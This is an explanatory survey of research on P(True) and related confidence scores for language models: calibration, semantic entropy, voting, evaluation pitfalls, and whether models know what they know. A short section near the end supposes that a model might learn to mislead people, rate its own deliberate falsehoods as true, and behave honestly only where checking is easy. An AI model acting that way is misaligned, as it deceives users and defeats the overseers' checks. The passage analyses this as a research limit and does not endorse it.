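### Selective answering

A risk–coverage curve shows how useful a confidence score is to a system that can withhold answers. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. To draw the curve, evaluators sort the answers from most to least confident and compute the risk at each level of coverage.

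In the first section's example of ten answers, the risk rises from 20% at 50% coverage to 40% at full coverage. With a useless score, the risk would be about 40% at every level of coverage.

Phalod reports several points on the curves for Qwen 7B:

| Questions and score | Wrong, 80% answered | Wrong, 50% answered | Share answered with at most 20% wrong | Share answered with at most 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
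| ARC, averaged likelihood | 36.9% | 36.2% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| ARC, summed likelihood | 23.5% | 14.8% | 67.9% | 33.4% |
| ARC, P(True) | 27.1% | 12.1% | 66.6% | 46.3% |
| TruthfulQA, averaged likelihood | 44.4% | 39.2% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| TruthfulQA, summed likelihood | 37.5% | 25.7% | 35.1% | 11.8% |
| TruthfulQA, P(True) | 39.5% | 35.1% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

On ARC, a system that tolerates 10% errors could answer 46% of the questions using P(True), compared with 33% using summed likelihood. On TruthfulQA, it could answer almost none of the questions using P(True), even if it tolerated 20% errors. Too many of the answers with the highest scores were wrong for any strict threshold to work, although the AUROC of 0.667 suggests that the score is modestly useful.

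The area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better, can rank two scores differently from AUROC. For Phi-2 on ARC, P(True) had a better AUROC than summed likelihood (0.759 against 0.693) but a worse area (0.275 against 0.233). The area also depends on how many answers are correct, and summing likelihoods probably picked correct answers more often than averaging them. Someone using Phi-2 on such questions would therefore make fewer errors with summed likelihood and avoid the second call to the model. Picking the answer by summed likelihood and judging it with P(True) might work better still, but Phalod did not test this combination.

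### Slips and shared misconceptions

Phalod suggests that models may be better at detecting some kinds of error than others. If a model makes a slip in reasoning, it may still have the knowledge to reject the result when it checks its answer. But if it has learned from its training text that watermelon seeds grow in your stomach, the same false belief affects both the answer and the check, so the model judges the wrong answer to be true.

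The figures for Phi-2 and the two Qwen models fit this hypothesis. The AUROC of P(True) was 0.15 to 0.22 lower on TruthfulQA than on ARC, while that of summed likelihood was only 0.01 to 0.06 lower.

Phalod acknowledges that two benchmarks cannot establish the cause. ARC and TruthfulQA differ in subject matter and wording as well as in the kinds of error they provoke, and nobody sorted the errors into slips and misconceptions. PaLM 2's AUROC of 0.738 also shows that self-evaluation doesn't always fail on questions about misconceptions.

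A better test would use a single benchmark and sort a model's wrong answers by how often they recur among repeated samples. Misconceptions should recur more often than slips, so if the hypothesis is right, P(True) should be lower for the wrong answers that rarely recur.

### Semantic entropy against P(True)

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the correct protein variant in one sample and a wrong one in the next. They say the method does not address errors a model makes consistently.

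In the original study, Kuhn and colleagues tested four base models from the OPT family, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. With ten samples per question, the largest model's semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the distinct meanings instead gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the ten samples averaged 1.9 distinct meanings when the model's answer was right and 3.9 when it was wrong.

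P(True) did so much worse on TriviaQA that the researchers left it out of one graph to avoid stretching the scale. But the test didn't reproduce the conditions in which P(True) had worked well. The largest OPT model in the study was smaller than the 52-billion-parameter model from 2022, and its prompt had room for 10 worked examples instead of 20.

Farquhar and colleagues made a fairer comparison in 2024, using six instruction-tuned models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and five question sets. The P(True) prompt included the model's sampled answers and up to 20 worked examples. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, the AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy without grouping, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal states.

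The list of samples gave the models the same evidence that semantic entropy uses, so the gap suggests that they used it less well than an explicit calculation does. This form of P(True) doesn't save computation either, since it needs all the samples plus a judgement. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, while semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81, and the researchers thought P(True) might become more competitive in very capable models.

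The researchers also split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim could answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers computed the semantic entropy of the answers. Semantic entropy again had a higher AUROC than P(True). However, when the most doubtful 20% of claims under each measure were withheld, P(True) left slightly fewer errors among the rest.

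Both studies come from the group that invented semantic entropy. An independent comparison by Matta and colleagues, from July 2026, tested agreement, a simpler measure. On their Qwen model's answers to SimpleQA, agreement had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.596 for P(True) and 0.559 for stated confidence. Agreement was also the best calibrated, although its calibration error was still large.

The 0.825 is higher than the AUROC of agreement on six other models from the Llama, Gemma, Gemini and Qwen families, which ranged from 0.56 to 0.74 on 200 questions. Matta and colleagues give P(True) results only for the main model, so the size of its disadvantage on the other six is unknown.

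Training on human preferences can also make agreement a worse measure of confidence. Nvidia's Nemotron is Llama 3.1 70B with further training of this kind, and the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.591 for the original to 0.498 for Nemotron. If a model learns to give the same answer every time, its answers will agree whether or not they are right.

### Stated confidence against P(True)

Researchers disagree about whether tuned models should write out their confidence or answer a True/False question. Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Just ask for calibration*, favoured stated confidence for models fine-tuned with human feedback. Matta and colleagues cite this work for the finding that stated confidence often has a lower calibration error, but they could not reproduce the good calibration that earlier studies reported. In their test, stated confidence and P(True) both clustered near certainty, even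 though many answers were wrong.

These results don't necessarily conflict, because the difficulty of the questions strongly affects calibration. A model that always states a confidence of 0.95 has an ECE of 0.10 if it answers 85% of the questions correctly, and 0.80 if it answers 15% correctly. The same way of asking for confidence can therefore look well calibrated on familiar trivia and very poorly calibrated on SimpleQA, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

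Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found in June 2026 that P(True) is often badly calibrated in tuned models. Stated confidence can therefore have a lower expected calibration error (ECE) without being better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling P(True) can reduce this disadvantage if enough marked answers are available.

Rescaling helps stated confidence less, because models tend to repeat a few round numbers. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 for most of Dai and Wang's questions, and no threshold or rescaling can separate answers with the same score. P(True) scores can still differ between such answers, as 0.99 and 0.999 do. The advantage was small for Matta and colleagues' Qwen model, where both scores ranked answers only slightly better than guessing.

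Stated confidence is more practical when a company's API doesn't return token probabilities. Asking the model for a True/False verdict many times and counting the results would also work, but it would take far more calls.

### P(True) as a weight in a vote

Agreement and P(True) can also work together. A common way to improve accuracy is to draw several samples and choose the most frequent answer. In a weighted vote, each sample counts in proportion to a confidence score:

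votes(a) = Σ w(i), summed over the samples i that give answer a

Taubenfeld and colleagues (2025) studied weighting each sampled answer's vote by its P(True) score. Suppose three sampled answers are Sydney, with scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and two are Canberra, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. An ordinary vote picks Sydney by three to two, but the weighted vote picks Canberra by 1.7 to 1.0.

Weighting votes by a confidence score helps only if the score separates right and wrong answers to the same question. A score that is high for every answer to an easy question and low for every answer to a hard one can have an excellent AUROC overall, but it won't change the result of a vote. Semantic entropy is an extreme case because it gives every answer to a question the same score.

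Scores close to 1 also make poor weights when samples vote on an answer. If three sampled answers are Sydney with a P(True) of 0.90 each and two are Canberra with 0.99 each, Sydney still wins by 2.70 to 1.98. Using exp(P(True) / τ) as the weight exaggerates the differences. With τ at 0.1, each Canberra sample counts 2.46 times as much as a Sydney sample, and Canberra wins. But if τ is too low, the single highest score decides the vote.

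Ren and colleagues sampled answers to TruthfulQA questions from PaLM 2 and chose the one with the highest probability of "Yes". This gave an accuracy of 59.1%, compared with 48.2% when they chose by summed likelihood and 52.8% by averaged likelihood. The method made little difference for GPT-3, with 67.8% against 67.2% for both likelihoods. They removed duplicate samples and did not compare these results with an ordinary vote, so the experiment doesn't show whether P(True) is better than choosing the most common answer.

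The strongest reason to expect some benefit from weighting votes by P(True) is Wang and Stengel-Eskin's finding that a corrected P(True) ranked answers better when averaged with agreement among samples. But a weighted vote needs a judgement for each sample, and someone could use that computation to draw more samples instead.

### How the evaluation can change the ranking

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, argue that the results of many comparisons between confidence measures depend on how the researchers marked the answers. Some researchers mark an answer by how many words it shares with a reference answer, while others use a language model to judge it. The two methods often mark different answers as right, so the confidence score that performs best often differs too.

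Marking answers by the words they share with a reference answer can favour confidence scores that depend on length. Kuhn and colleagues used ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, and counted an answer as correct if it scored above 0.3. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1, but "The capital city of Australia is Canberra" scores only 0.25 in the usual version of ROUGE-L, because six of its seven words are not in the reference. This rule would mark the longer answer as wrong even though it is right, and any confidence score that is lower for long answers would appear to have detected an error. Kuhn and colleagues reported that their results held up under other marking rules.

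To see how much such choices matter, Ielanskyi and colleagues compared 14 scores on several sets of questions. They counted how often each score ranked in the top three, first using the average result from several language-model graders, then using the marking method that favoured that score most.

| Score | In the top three, average of graders | In the top three, most favourable marking |
|---|---|---|
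| P(True) | 25% | 38% |
| Averaged likelihood (perplexity) | 13% | 44% |
| Summed likelihood of the most probable answer | 38% | 69% |
| Semantic entropy with averaged likelihoods | 56% | 67% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |

Answer length, which involves no judgement, ranked in the top three more often than P(True), so a new confidence score should at least do better than a token count.

Grading errors do less harm when they are random. If a grader marks a share p of answers wrongly at random, and about half the answers are right, the measured AUROC becomes

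measured AUROC = (1 − 2p) × true AUROC + p

If a grader marks 10% of answers incorrectly at random, a confidence measure with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to have 0.74, and one with 0.70 appears to have 0.66. The gap between the two measures shrinks, but their order stays the same. The order can change when the errors are systematic, for instance when the grader wrongly rejects long answers more often than short ones.

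When a single language model did the grading, the standard deviation of a measured result was as high as 0.04, so a difference of a few hundredths between two scores may not be real. Using four different graders roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten helped little more. Tasks with an exact test, such as writing programs that must run correctly, avoid this problem.

Ielanskyi and colleagues also ranked the scores with the Elo system from chess, counting each combination of a model and a dataset as a game between two scores. The tasks included ordinary questions, programming, and tasks in which a text must meet exact requirements. P(True) did not excel at any of them, and no other score was best at all of them. Summed likelihood did well on long programs, even though it needs no computation beyond generating the answer.

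## Whether P(True) shows that a model knows what it knows

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) distinguish two questions that their paper's title, "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know", combines. They describe P(True) as addressing a question about the world, which is whether people would generally accept an answer as correct. Any competent judge could address that question, whoever wrote the answer. "Do I know this?" is a question about the model, since different models know different things.

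Well-calibrated P(True) scores don't by themselves show that a model has self-knowledge. Suppose a model answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia and then gives that answer a P(True) of 0.98. Another model, or a person with an atlas, could reach the same verdict without any information about the first model. If the scores are well calibrated over thousands of such answers, the model is a good judge of facts about capitals.

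### P(IK), a prediction made before any answer

To study whether a model knows what it knows, Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to produce a different score, P(IK), where IK is short for "I know". They added an output to the network, called a value head, that turns the model's internal state at the last token of a question into a probability. The model has no proposed answer to check at that point, so it can only predict whether it will answer correctly.

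The training labels came from the model's own answers to each question, sampled 30 times at a temperature of 1. If 20 answers were right, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The ordinary prediction loss on these copies is lowest when P(IK) is 0.67, the share of right answers. The researchers trained the whole network along with the value head, so P(IK) shows what a model can learn about its own results rather than what it could have reported before this training.

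The share of right answers is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. The AI researcher Owain Evans pointed out that a model asked to name a composite number from 1 to 100 would be right about 75% of the time by picking at random.

On new TriviaQA questions, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. The table shows how well P(IK) transferred to other tasks. The last column gives results for a version trained on the first four tasks, so GSM8K was new to both versions.

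| AUROC of P(IK) | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The version of P(IK) trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score on them was 0.194, compared with 0.042 after training on all four tasks. On Lambada it gave uniformly low scores. A model with a general sense of what it knows should not need separate training for each kind of question, so these results suggest that much of P(IK) was task-specific.

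P(IK) responded sensibly to new information in the prompt, even though the training questions came without any. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the score was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. But the article would make the question easier for any reader, so the rise doesn't show that the model was assessing itself.

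### Two models with different training data

P(IK) might measure only how hard a question is in general. A question about the capital of France would then score high and one about an obscure rodeo museum would score low, whichever model was answering. Kadavath and colleagues raised this possibility and tested it with two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design. Model A was trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and model B on one copy of it mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text.

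The two models got many of the same TriviaQA questions right and many of the same ones wrong, and those questions can't be used to tell the two explanations apart. The researchers therefore looked at the 650 questions that only model A answered correctly and the 826 that only model B did.

| Average P(IK) | From model A | From model B |
|---|---|---|
| The 650 questions only A answered correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
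| The 826 questions only B answered correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model's average score was higher on the questions that it could answer. If the scores measured only general difficulty, both models should have had the higher average on the same set of questions. The result is good evidence that P(IK) contains some information specific to the model, but the differences of 0.055 and 0.068 are small.

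The result also doesn't show where the information came from. Each model had trained on labels showing which questions it got right. If A is strong on classical literature and B on pop music, any model could learn this from the labels. A model could therefore predict its own accuracy from its past results, without any access to its own knowledge.

The researchers addressed this by training each model to predict the other's results as well as its own. The table gives the AUROC.

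| Model trained to predict | A's results | B's results |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| Model B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

B predicted its own results better than A did, but A was no better than B at predicting A's. Kadavath and colleagues call this mixed but encouraging. B may have been slightly better at the task in general, which would hide an advantage for A. Averaging across the two models cancels out such a difference. Their average AUROC was 0.868 on their own results and 0.855 on each other's, an advantage of 0.013. This is weak evidence because it comes from only one pair of models.

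### Whether another model predicts correctness as well

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran the same kind of test on newer models, for P(True) as well as P(IK). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether an answer to an MMLU question was correct, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. One version gave the model the question and the full answer, as with P(True), and the other gave it only the question, as with P(IK).

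| AUROC | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen predicting its own results | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama predicting Qwen's results | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama predicting its own results | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen predicting Llama's results | 0.753 | 0.875 |

When the models could see the answers, Qwen was much better than Llama at judging whether Llama's answers were correct. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 78.3% for Llama. A more knowledgeable model may therefore give a better confidence score than the model that wrote the answer.

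With only the question, the models had an average AUROC of 0.755 on their own results and 0.743 on each other's, almost the same advantage as in 2022. With the answer visible, they did worse on their own results (0.813) than on each other's (0.830). The smaller models show the same pattern. Two pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had advantages of 0.005 and 0.009 on questions alone, and one pair had a disadvantage of 0.014 with answers.

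All these differences are close to the noise. The paper's two results for Qwen2.5-7B predicting its own correctness from questions alone differ by 0.011. Still, it would make sense for a model to be at a disadvantage when it is also shown its answers, because it tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible.

Fine-tuning might have erased self-knowledge that the models had before, so the researchers also compared five models without fine-tuning them. Each model predicted whether its own answers and those of the other four were correct. The average AUROC was 0.685 for a model's own answers and 0.694 for the others'. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five models' answers, and its lowest AUROC was on its own answers.

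Xiao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on the results of eight models, including itself. It predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 after training on its own results alone. They conclude that models learn to predict correctness from past results, not by introspection. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because training on all eight models provided eight times as many examples. Still, other models' results could help only if models tend to succeed and fail for similar reasons.

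That similarity could also hide a model's knowledge of itself. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Masked by Consensus* that when two models usually succeed on the same questions, anything that predicts one model's success will also predict the other's. They trained simple classifiers on three models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Each classifier used one model's activations at the end of a question to predict whether that model or another would answer correctly.

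On the full test sets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so Ashuach and colleagues tested the same classifiers only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, much as Kadavath and colleagues had done with A and B. On factual questions, the models' own activations now gave better predictions, and their lead in AUROC was still 0.015 to 0.034 when the researchers added a 32-billion-parameter model to the comparison. The models' own activations had no lead on maths problems.

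The factual advantage appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network and grew in later layers. This fits the idea that the advantage comes from retrieving a fact from memory, which may succeed in one model and fail in another. The difficulty of a maths problem may depend more on the problem than on the model.

Testing only on disagreements probably exaggerates the advantage. On these questions, one model succeeds only when the other fails, so a classifier that has learned to expect them to succeed or fail together will make errors. However, these errors can occur only if the activations contain information about their own model's success, beyond the general difficulty of the question. The test is therefore better evidence that model-specific information exists than of how much there is.

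Studies of how well models predict other aspects of their behaviour also disagree. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own and each other's behaviour, and found that each was as good at predicting the other as at predicting itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations from models of other families that had given the same answers. This was true even for Gemma 3 models, which have no separate reasoning text to draw on. Neither result is about correctness, so a model could have some insight into its own behaviour and still be no better than other models at judging whether its answers are correct.

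### Whether models recognise their own writing

P(True) doesn't require a model to know that it wrote the answer, but a model that recognised its own writing could in principle take into account the mistakes it typically makes.

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found little sign in *Know Thyself?* that models recognize their own writing. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then read all the texts and chose which of the ten had written each one. Accuracy was between 10% and 11% for both lengths, compared with 10% for random guessing. With the longer texts, only four models ever named themselves, and 97.7% of all answers named GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts.

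The models did no better when asked yes or no whether they had written a text. Answering "no" every time would have been right 90% of the time, but average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. Reluctance to claim authorship may partly explain this. GPT-5's reasoning on one text included the statement that claiming authorship without certainty was not a good idea.

*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether up to 21 models could recognize their own writing. Some tests showed a model a single text, and others showed it a pair of texts, one of which it had written. Models were usually more accurate on the easier paired test, where they could compare styles. This difference helps explain why earlier studies disagreed.

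Models also tended to identify whichever text they judged better as their own. Their accuracy was very high when the other author was a weaker model and below chance when it was a stronger one. To allow for this, the researchers estimated accuracy against an author with an equal rating on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences. With pairs of texts in the user's turn, estimated accuracy was above chance for 21 of 23 model configurations, and clearly above it for 17. With a single text in the model's own turn, every estimate was within five percentage points of chance.

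Some models can therefore recognise their own writing when they have something to compare it with. The usual P(True) prompt shows one short answer, which contains few clues about who wrote it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models have more confidence in an answer when it is placed in their own turn, but this is more likely due to the answer's position than its style.

### Comparing P(True) with a model's internal activations

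A model might contain information about its answers that P(True) doesn't reveal. Researchers look for it by training a classifier on the activations the model produces as it processes a question and an answer, then comparing the classifier's scores with P(True).

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, did this with Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, the makers of products, the record labels of musicians and the authors of books. Each model answered every question about 1,000 times, and the researchers added the correct answer if it never came up. For each question, they measured knowledge as the share of pairs, one right answer and one wrong, in which the right answer had the higher score:

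K = (pairs with the right answer scored higher) / (all pairs)

The classifier did better than P(True) and sequence likelihood in all three models. The relative gap averaged 40%, which is the difference between a K of 0.50 and one of 0.70. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

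Because K compares answers to the same question, the classifier could not do well just by learning which questions are hard. Gekhman and colleagues interpret the gap as hidden knowledge, or information in the model that its outputs don't express.

However, the classifier had another advantage, because it was trained on answers already marked right or wrong and P(True) was not. The classifier could have learned, for example, that a model names famous authors too often when it doesn't know who wrote a book. That information about the model's mistakes would come from the labels. Labels can also improve P(True), as Xie and colleagues showed by fine-tuning on marked answers. A fair comparison would give both methods the same labels and also test a classifier on another model's activations.

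Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that much of the knowledge that seems hidden inside a model is already present in the probabilities it assigns to its possible verdicts. They gave models a set of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest had been made invalid by a single change. Qwen3-0.6B replied "YES" every time, so its written verdicts did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. The researchers then compared a classifier trained on its activations with the "YES" logit minus the "NO" logit, the same difference that determines a normalised P(True).

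| AUROC | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Written verdict | 0.50 | not reported |
| "YES" logit minus "NO" logit | 0.887 | 0.980 |
| Classifier on activations | 0.964 | 0.989 |

The small model gave "YES" the higher logit for every conclusion, but by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid. Moving the threshold raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. The classifier's remaining advantage was about 0.08 for the small model and almost zero for the larger one.

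A classifier trained on the activations of a different model, Phi-3.5, reached 0.990 on the same conclusions. The information was therefore about logic, and another model's activations could provide it at least as well. Villuri and colleagues also warn about experiments in which models write their own answers, because a classifier that used only ten features of the visible text did at least as well there as classifiers with access to activations.

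The logic test differs from Gekhman's in that the models did not write the conclusions and the prompt contained everything they needed, whereas Gekhman's questions depended on memory. The small gap in logic doesn't rule out a larger gap for facts, but it does show that a bad written verdict is not evidence of hidden knowledge until someone has checked the token probabilities.

A gap that remains after these checks would show that a trained observer can extract the information from the model's activations. It would not show that the model uses that information when it judges its answer, so it would not be evidence of self-knowledge in a strong sense.

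### Common beliefs and deception

Kadavath and colleagues named two limits that better calibration would not remove. One is that base models learn by imitating human writing, so the experiments can't separate what is true from what people say. Suppose nearly every text and the answer key give the same false date for a battle. A model that gives this date a P(True) of 0.99 will look accurate and well calibrated. The problem would matter most if AI systems came to know things that people don't. A classifier on activations has the same limit, because people's beliefs also determine its training labels.

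P(True) may also fail to reveal deception. A model might learn to mislead people, for instance because they reward pleasant falsehoods during training. If it gave a false answer on purpose, it could also assign a high probability to "True" when asked about it. Good calibration on trivia or exam questions would not rule this out, because the model might be honest wherever people can easily check.

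Activations might help here, since a classifier that reads them doesn't depend on the model's reply. But the classifiers described above were trained on ordinary mistakes, and a deliberate falsehood may produce quite different activations. The gaps they found aren't signs of deception either. Qwen3-0.6B always answered "YES" because of a general bias toward that word, which is a much simpler explanation than an intention to mislead.

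### Fact-checking or modest self-knowledge

The best argument that P(True) is ordinary fact-checking is that the score doesn't seem to depend on whose answer the model is judging. The 2022 prompt works equally well for a person's answer. When researchers vary the judge, a more knowledgeable model usually does better than a less knowledgeable one, even if the less knowledgeable one wrote the answer. On this view, P(True) is useful because models have learned a good deal about the world, and it fails when that knowledge is missing or wrong.

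The best argument for self-knowledge is that a probability such as 0.6 reflects how much this particular model has learned, since the proposed answer is either true or false. A better-informed model should give a different number. A model whose scores match its own rate of error is sensitive to the limits of its knowledge. The A and B experiment and the factual results of Ashuach and colleagues add some evidence that models also contain information about those limits that outsiders lack.

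A defender of the fact-checking view could accept most of this. A weather forecaster can give well-calibrated chances of rain by studying the clouds, without thinking about her own mind. Her forecasts depend on what she knows, but they are about the weather. If self-knowledge only requires confidence that varies with what a model knows, a well-calibrated P(True) that also separates right answers from wrong ones is enough. The evidence is much weaker if self-knowledge requires information that an equally capable outsider couldn't get. That evidence is mainly small advantages in predicting success on factual questions before an answer is given, and those came from trained predictors, not from P(True).
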